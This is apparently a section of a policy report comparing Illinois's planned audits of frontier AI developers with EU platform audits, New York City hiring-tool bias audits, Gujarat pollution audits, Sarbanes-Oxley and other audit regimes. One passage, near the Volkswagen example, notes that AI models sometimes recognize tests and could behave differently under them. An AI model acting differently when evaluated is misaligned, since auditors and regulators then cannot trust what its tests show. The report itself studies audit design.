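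Illinois could adopt one part of the European approach without creating its own AI Office. If it restored the wider access for state officials that was in the May 11 draft, the Attorney General would get the evidence that the auditor chose to record. Ordering a model off the market would still require a new power and people qualified to use it.

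## Two digital audit mandates already in force: large platforms in the EU and hiring software in New York City

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly outside bias audits of automated hiring tools. As in Illinois, companies choose and pay the auditors.

### How the platform audits work

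The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For most of them, the auditor has to check between 60 and 90 obligations, plus any commitments under voluntary codes of conduct.

Some obligations are simple, such as giving the authorities a point of contact, while others are very open-ended. The law professor Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, health and children. These two articles are the DSA's closest equivalent to an AI developer's duty to manage catastrophic risk.

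The limits on auditors are somewhat stricter than in Illinois. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an independent study of the first audit reports, explains that a firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or take a fee that depends on the result. In the previous 12 months, the firm also must not have sold the platform services related to the subject of the audit, though a firm that gives the platform tax advice could probably still qualify. Auditors also get much better access than Illinois guarantees, including to data, premises, staff and algorithms.

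The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. For each obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why it could not reach one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. For example, a platform with 70 obligations and an independent 2% chance of failing each would get a negative overall opinion about three times in four. The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, and the individual conclusions are much more informative.

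Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has one month to answer the auditor's recommendations in writing. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and set out another way to comply. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can use the report in its supervision and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA.

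### The published rounds

Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. The table gives Zornetta's count of obligations for nine of the services.

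| Service | Auditor | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not judged because of an investigation | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon Store | KPMG | 69 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
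| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

Other tallies look harsher because they count partial compliance as failure. *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in *Compact*, describes 18 of the 19 reports as negative, including those in which the auditor approved everything except certain points.

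The second round of audit reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, of which 19 received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them of any service, although it kept the same auditor. Part of that increase may come from KPMG's method, which applied Wikipedia's result for each article of the law to every obligation within that article.

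Companies began publishing the third round of audit reports in November 2026, and some were still missing on December 1. Reliable figures for what platforms pay for these audits are hard to find.

### Wrong numbers and borrowed definitions

The auditors did some of their most useful work on the platforms' published statistics. Deloitte applied the fashion retailer Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's public report. Deloitte also found that Booking.com had misreported the number of orders it had received from national authorities about illegal or unsafe products. EY found that Facebook and Instagram had left out required information about limits on users' ability to earn money. Outside readers could not have found most of these errors. Deloitte could not tell whether LinkedIn's numbers were right, because the company had no documented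 inventory of the systems that produced them.

Auditors were much less willing to decide what the law means. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no place where EY interpreted the DSA itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Facebook, for example, defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It suspends people for "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for just 24 hours.

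Publishing those definitions is still useful, because outsiders can now criticize them. But an auditor who accepts them is checking whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law. Platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this feed after they chose it, and EY did not mention the problem.

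The same approach weakened checks on algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook, EY accepted the age that users gave as the test of certainty, although children often lie about their age. For YouTube, EY reported that the service sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but did not give an error rate or explain how it had checked.

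KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it lacked the evidence to determine whether changing the recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the year, because the system kept changing. Solarova and colleagues observe that platforms got worse results when auditors admitted such limits, while unsupported claims of success passed. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor who wants to please a client would notice the incentive not to admit the limits of its evidence.

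EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers. Holznagel calls this a white flag. Recommendation algorithms are a main source of the risks that worried lawmakers, so these reports leave out much of what readers want to know.

### Silence during investigations

The largest gaps in the reports come from the auditors' own policy. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised its members that in many cases they should not judge whether a platform complies with an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform over it, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. EY therefore gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, even though it said Facebook had cooperated fully.

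This reasoning is weak. Someone else may always know more than the auditor, who can deal with that by stating what evidence it examined. Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for investigations. The duties under investigation are presumably the ones where an independent opinion would be most useful. Albert suggests that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but the result is a less complete audit for platforms under suspicion than for others.

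FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow this practice. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, which the Commission was already investigating at X. FTI found, for instance, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system contributed to those risks. X also claimed to have assessed risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment.

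X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission might disagree with them. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. BDO found no breaches of the obligations it did judge, whereas FTI had found nine the year before. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the investigations. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some of its practices may have improved. But the DSA did not prevent a company from replacing the one auditor that had criticized it on its most important duties.

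### When the Commission reached its own findings

The Commission's decisions offer a rough check on the auditors. In the first audit of AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, KPMG judged no obligation outright unmet, but it declined to judge 19, including those on systemic risk. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks from unsafe and counterfeit goods, as Corder (2026) reported in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. KPMG had not contradicted the Commission, but it had given the public no warning of these failures.

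On another question, FTI concluded in its audit that X had met its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already issued preliminary findings that it had not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including that one. An auditor willing to criticize its client can therefore still miss a violation or interpret the law too leniently.

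Two other cases are weaker evidence about the quality of audits. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. In the first audit, KPMG had not judged whether TikTok met its systemic-risk duties. The shopping site Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, and the Commission fined it €200 million in 2026.

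The Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, so these cases are not a fair sample of audit quality. Auditors also tend to skip the obligations under investigation, so few of their findings directly contradict the Commission's. Still, the Commission uncovered the most serious known failures, and it had its own powers to investigate them. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG's analysis.

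### Signs of improvement

Platforms' results improved between the first two rounds. The share of obligations with a negative conclusion fell from 11% to 6%, and the share with a fully positive one rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG reports large improvements in transparency reporting and in the design of websites and apps. Recommendation systems had some negative conclusions in the first round and none in the second.

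KPMG sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The two rounds also covered different services, and X had changed to an auditor that gave no negative conclusions. Some improvement probably came from the Commission's investigations and guidance, not the audits. But many of the failures in the first reports concerned documentation or missing data, which a company can usually fix in a year once an auditor has listed them.

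Harder problems remained in the second round, when 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. In the third round, FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. An auditor can't make a company change if it is willing to defend its position in public, and only the Commission can take the matter further.

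### New York's bias audits

New York City's law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The central calculation is the "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

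Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit need not cover age or disability. It also need not test whether the tool picks good workers, so a program that chose candidates at random would tend to score very well.

Even this narrow test leaves companies and auditors some discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets a company leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the omission. Under the rules, the auditor also decides how to examine the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the law's unsolved problems. They work for a company that has built its own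 software for these audits.

### Employers who decide for themselves

The larger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a recruiter sees a computer's score for each résumé and then interviews the top candidates. If the employer decides that the score counts no more than the interview, it needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that decision.

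For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audit reports and notices required by New York City's law. They found reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no report might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software wasn't covered.

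Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. These public reports may give far too favorable a picture of hiring software in general, because an employer can see the result before deciding whether its tool falls under the law, and employers with good results have much more reason to publish.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so few would know to complain. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

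### Lessons for audits of AI developers

Illinois has largely avoided New York's coverage problem. Developers can't reasonably dispute whether their revenue exceeds $500 million, and the public list of registered companies will show whose audit reports to expect. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to hide, but few developers are near the revenue threshold, and officials could question each of them. They should do so without waiting for complaints, because outsiders would have as much trouble detecting an unregistered frontier model as job applicants have detecting a hiring algorithm.

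New York's use of a single statistic would work poorly for AI safety audits. It makes results easy to compare, but no one number measures whether a developer controls catastrophic risk, and a company could train its models to do well on whichever number the law required.

The European audits resemble the Illinois ones more closely, and Illinois may well rely on some of the same accounting firms. If the Illinois Attorney General began investigating a developer, its auditor might decline to judge the duties under investigation, as the firms did in Europe. The European Commission can then demand evidence and reach its own conclusion, but the Illinois Attorney General might have only a redacted report to start from. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating that an investigation is no reason for an auditor to withhold a conclusion. They could also copy the European duty to answer auditors'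 recommendations in writing, which would take developers little work and show which recommendations they had rejected.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties. If its audit follows the timetable of the first platforms, the report will become public in early 2028, just as the Illinois audit duty begins. The auditor will be able to examine the risks ChatGPT poses to users and public security, but probably won't be able to examine a more powerful model that OpenAI uses only internally.

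An Illinois auditor could usefully copy what Deloitte did at Zalando. For example, if a developer's transparency report states that a model scored 31% on a test of biological knowledge, the auditor can check that figure by applying the company's scoring rules to the model's recorded answers. This requires no agreement about how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must have kept the answers.

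## What mandatory audits achieved in other industries

It is too early to say whether the European and New York audits have made platforms safer or hiring fairer. Other industries have had mandatory audits for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, in a few cases by experiment. Most of these studies compare one kind of audit with another, because the law already required audits of every company available to study.

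### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its dirtiest factories since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Ordinarily, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

The formal safeguards were stronger than those in Illinois. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify a firm for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Yet everyone involved considered the audits unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average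 of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
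- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers made unannounced checks at plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

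Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% just below it, but the engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

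The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per liter against a legal limit of 30, so many were still far above the limit after the improvement. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

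Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved heavy penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behavior only when a heavy penalty was likely.

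Supporters of AI audits often cite this experiment, which shows that auditors report more honestly under better rules and that some polluters respond. It doesn't show that audits are better than no audits, because both groups of plants had them. The ordinary audits may have achieved almost nothing, since the regulator trusted them so little that it barely reviewed them. The experiment also tested the new rules together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But random assignment and the re-checks might each have achieved little without the other.

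Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the changes at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to tell whether the effect lasts, because auditors could eventually collude with the people who check them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator changed its own scheme to assign auditors at random.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a companion experiment by the same researchers, in which the regulator doubled its inspections at some plants. This increased compliance only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, whereas the regulator's staff already had a fair idea of which plants were the worst. More frequent checks may therefore not improve results if they go to the wrong places.

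### When auditors compete for customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards, and drivers can choose any licensed garage. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price. Drivers mostly want to pass, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within about two city blocks raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, a garage passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed.

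The study is observational and includes no direct observations of cheating. Two other results make it unlikely that the pattern arises simply because cars are in better condition where garages are close together. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was also largely confined to cars built before 2001. Their onboard computers are easier to manipulate because the rules allow two self-checks to be incomplete, instead of one for newer cars.

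New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, although a new garage with no rivals nearby was slightly stricter than average. Most auditors of frontier AI will be new to the work. Training more auditors would relieve the shortage, but if developers continue to choose their own, it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

The problem persisted in New York despite oversight. The state checked every garage at least once in 2010, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Even so, a garage could still expect to get away with occasionally passing a car that should have failed.

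Clothing and electronics brands also rely on outside auditors to look for child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzes one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares each factory's audits with one another, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as industry or location.

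The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, which is evidence for rotating auditors, though the effect is small. Training mattered more. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. All-female and mixed teams reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams, but the reason is unclear from the data.

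The effect of who paid looks much smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. One possible explanation is that auditors had a reason to be careful even when the factory paid, because the brands had some interest in accurate reports. A scandal at a supplier could damage a brand's reputation.

These figures count the violations auditors recorded, and nobody independently checked how many there were. On average, auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. This decline is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the factory may have fixed its problems or its managers may have learned what to hide. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) treats whether such monitoring raises labor standards as an open question, and finds that improvement is more likely under some conditions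 than others.

### Compulsory audits of financial controls

The closest American precedent for the Illinois audit is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also examine the controls and give an opinion on them. An Illinois auditor will likewise assess internal controls, but the controls will concern safety rather than financial reporting.

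Congress has permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the outside audit of their controls, and newly listed companies can be exempt for up to five years. Researchers can therefore roughly compare companies with and without a compulsory audit, which the Gujarat experiment did not allow.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective and did not fix them. The paper estimated that this reduced their operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the savings. It also estimated that their combined market value would have fallen by $935 million sooner if investors had known the controls were ineffective. It would be wrong to add this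 to the $719 million, because a delayed fall in price partly moves losses from one shareholder to another.

About 9.3% of exempt companies that reported effective controls were misreporting, according to a summary of the research by the law blog freewritings.law (2018). All exempt companies therefore saved money, but at the expense of shareholders in the few that misreported. The figures depend on how well the researchers identified the misreporters, since no auditor had examined their controls. Still, the study suggests that an outside check can be worth its price even if most companies would have passed.

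GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's investigative agency, gives weaker evidence pointing the same way. In a sample of 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, 73% of exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. But exempt companies are smaller, and small companies tend to have weaker controls whether or not anyone audits them. GAO also warns that its sample doesn't represent all companies.

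The costs are easier to see. In GAO's sample, companies that lost their exemption paid a median of $219,000 (13%) more for their audits that year, and fees then leveled off. Companies also spend money on software and staff time. An older survey suggests auditors' fees made up almost half the total cost of complying with Section 404.

Audits cost small companies more relative to their size. In the early years of the law, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. The article also cites RAND research that found the costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market. But in 2011, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found no conclusive evidence that the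 outside check deterred companies from listing, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

The argument over Sarbanes-Oxley has continued for more than two decades. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2025, Representative Ann Wagner asked whether the law's most burdensome provisions were discouraging companies from going public (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers, told the same subcommittee that financial regulation can have important indirect costs for companies of any size. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois spares small companies the audit fees, but if AI audits also have such indirect costs, it would not remove every serious cost.

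The first version of the audit also included procedures that the PCAOB later considered unnecessary and dropped when it replaced the standard in 2007. The SEC's staff found that costs had fallen since then. They also concluded, in a study quoted by Claims Journal, that Section 404 improves the reliability of financial reporting. Legislators who require AI audits should probably expect the first few rounds to be inefficient and plan to revise the rules.

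### Who checks the auditors

The effects of the PCAOB's inspections are hard to study because it inspects every firm that audits listed American companies. The best opportunity came from foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors must also register with the board, but some governments refused to let American inspectors into their countries.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. The evidence is observational, and countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways. But both groups worked under the same American standards, so the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more willing to report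 problems.

Oversight also reduced the number of auditors. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, and that the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed. The thousands of listed companies still had plenty of auditors to choose from. In frontier AI, losing even two or three firms could leave some developers without a qualified auditor, so an overseer would have to raise standards more gradually.

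Inspections have not made careful audits routine. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and too little evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But these failures occurred in an old, wealthy profession with detailed standards, among auditors who knew that an inspector might read their files.

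Some auditors have also cheated their inspectors. KPMG hired employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let staff revise those files in advance. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An overseer of AI auditors would be at least as exposed to such leaks, because so few people have the expertise to audit AI developers or to inspect those audits.

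A House committee approved a bill to move the board's duties to the SEC. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports the bill and says the board failed to protect Americans from fraudulent Chinese companies.

### Random safety inspections by the state

The clearest evidence that outside checks can prevent harm comes from government inspections. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked.

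Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury-claim costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the chance that the business survived. They could have missed small effects, but inspections clearly didn't ruin many employers.

The comparison group in this study had no random inspections, so the results answer a question that the Gujarat experiment left open. Some of those workplaces may have had other inspections, for instance after a complaint, so the study measures the effect of an additional visit. The results may not apply to private auditors, because a state inspector doesn't need to keep the employer as a client and can start proceedings that end in a fine.

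The same researchers later studied a federal program covering a larger and more dangerous group of workplaces. The program targeted those with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they reported that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing its targets better. This is consistent with the disappointing result in Gujarat, where the extra inspections did not go to the worst plants.

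### Passing an audit just before a disaster

In July 2011 an auditor visited Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave its packing plant a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. Within a week, people began falling ill from listeria bacteria on its cantaloupes. The outbreak made 147 people ill and killed 33 of them. Federal investigators later found pools of water on the floor, hard-to-clean machinery, and listeria on 13 of the 39 surfaces they tested.

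The auditor had seen some of the problems and recorded that the farm no longer added disinfectant to the water it used to wash the melons. But the scoring system was based on ordinary industry practice and did not treat this as a reason to fail the plant, although nonbinding federal guidance recommended more care. The audit failed mainly because of its criteria. The visit was also short, arranged in advance, and included no tests for bacteria. The farm's customers had demanded the audit, and no law required it.

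A year later, fire broke out at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, and killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows kept many from escaping. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of setting the fire, but arson doesn't explain why the workers were trapped.

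The criteria were adequate here, because no sensible reading of a fire safety standard allows locked exits. The audit failed because of how the certifier obtained its evidence. RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, had left the inspection to a local subcontractor and had not visited the factory. Its independence was also weak, since the factory was the paying client. If RINA had sent its own staff unannounced to even a few of the factories it certified, it would have had some chance of noticing that its subcontractor was missing obvious dangers.

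The third case, at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), lasted much longer. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had no permission to use, and sold implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so employees could hide the industrial silicone. TÜV never examined PIP's purchasing records or tested an implant from its stock. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

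TÜV's audits of PIP failed mainly because TÜV did not see the evidence it needed, much of which it could have asked for. The purchasing records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. TÜV also missed a chance to follow up after American regulators publicly warned PIP in 2000 about poor manufacturing of another type of implant.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to make surprise visits, and the developer will usually know months ahead which records the auditor plans to read.

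These disasters are a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 factories have audits and suffer two deadly fires, while 10,000 similar factories have no audits and suffer ten. The audits would have prevented eight fires, but the news would focus on the two factories that burned after passing their audits. When an auditor finds a locked exit and the manager opens it, usually nobody hears about it. The three cases show how audits can fail, but not how often they do or whether the companies would have been safer without an audit.

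### How much of this applies to AI developers

Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains and corporate accounts do. That is probably true, but the evidence from those industries weighs against copying their audits unchanged. The most successful checks had an independent way to establish the facts, such as a second measurement or a government inspector, and someone with the power to punish violations. The Illinois audit guarantees neither a second check nor an official who sees the full report. Its auditor is hired and paid much as auditors were under Gujarat's old rules.

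The comparison is a little unfair to Illinois, because the Gujarat auditors produced hundreds of cheap reports that hardly anyone read, while journalists, rivals and safety researchers will study each of the first dozen reports on AI developers. An auditor caught missing something obvious could lose its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with a few prominent auditors, but they note that it has not kept reports reliable without oversight, even in highly concentrated American markets.

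The small number of developers makes some of the remedies easier to apply. Officials could re-check part of every audit each year, instead of re-checking a random fifth of audits. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. If only four auditors were qualified and two had conflicts of interest with a developer, only two would be left to choose from, and the developer could often guess which one was coming.

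It is also harder to say what an AI auditor should measure. Engineers in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter of air, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. However, a second auditor could re-check many of the facts in a compliance audit, such as the date and score of a test. The lessons of Gujarat therefore apply much better to compliance audits than to reviews of whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

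Repeating a measurement doesn't help if what is being measured behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to AEI. A second laboratory using the same test would have confirmed the false result. AI models sometimes recognize tests too, so repeating a test on them could mislead in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found fiercer competition among carmakers leads to more cheating, which is worrying for an industry as competitive as AI.

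An audit of an AI developer goes out of date much sooner than an audit of a factory. However, a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second auditor repeat last month's test on it, while an engineer who returns to a factory ten days later measures different smoke. A rule requiring developers to preserve audited versions would therefore make re-checks more precise than they were in Gujarat.

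The hardest difference to overcome is that the harms are rare. Workplace injuries are common enough that a 9% reduction could be detected across 818 workplaces. If each of 12 developers had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and audits cut this to 0.5%, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 30% without the audits and 55% with them. A decade without disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the audits had worked, even though they had halved the risk. Legislators who wanted to know sooner would have to track something more frequent, such as how often a second auditor contradicts the first, or how many of the problems in one year's report the company fixes by the next.

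## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

The first audits required by Illinois are due in 2028, so the closest evidence for now comes from reviews that developers agreed to, many of them by METR. METR mostly judged whether a company's argument about risk was convincing, which makes its reviews closer to adequacy reviews than to compliance audits. They still show what capable outsiders can find when a frontier developer gives them access.

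### Anthropic's risk reports

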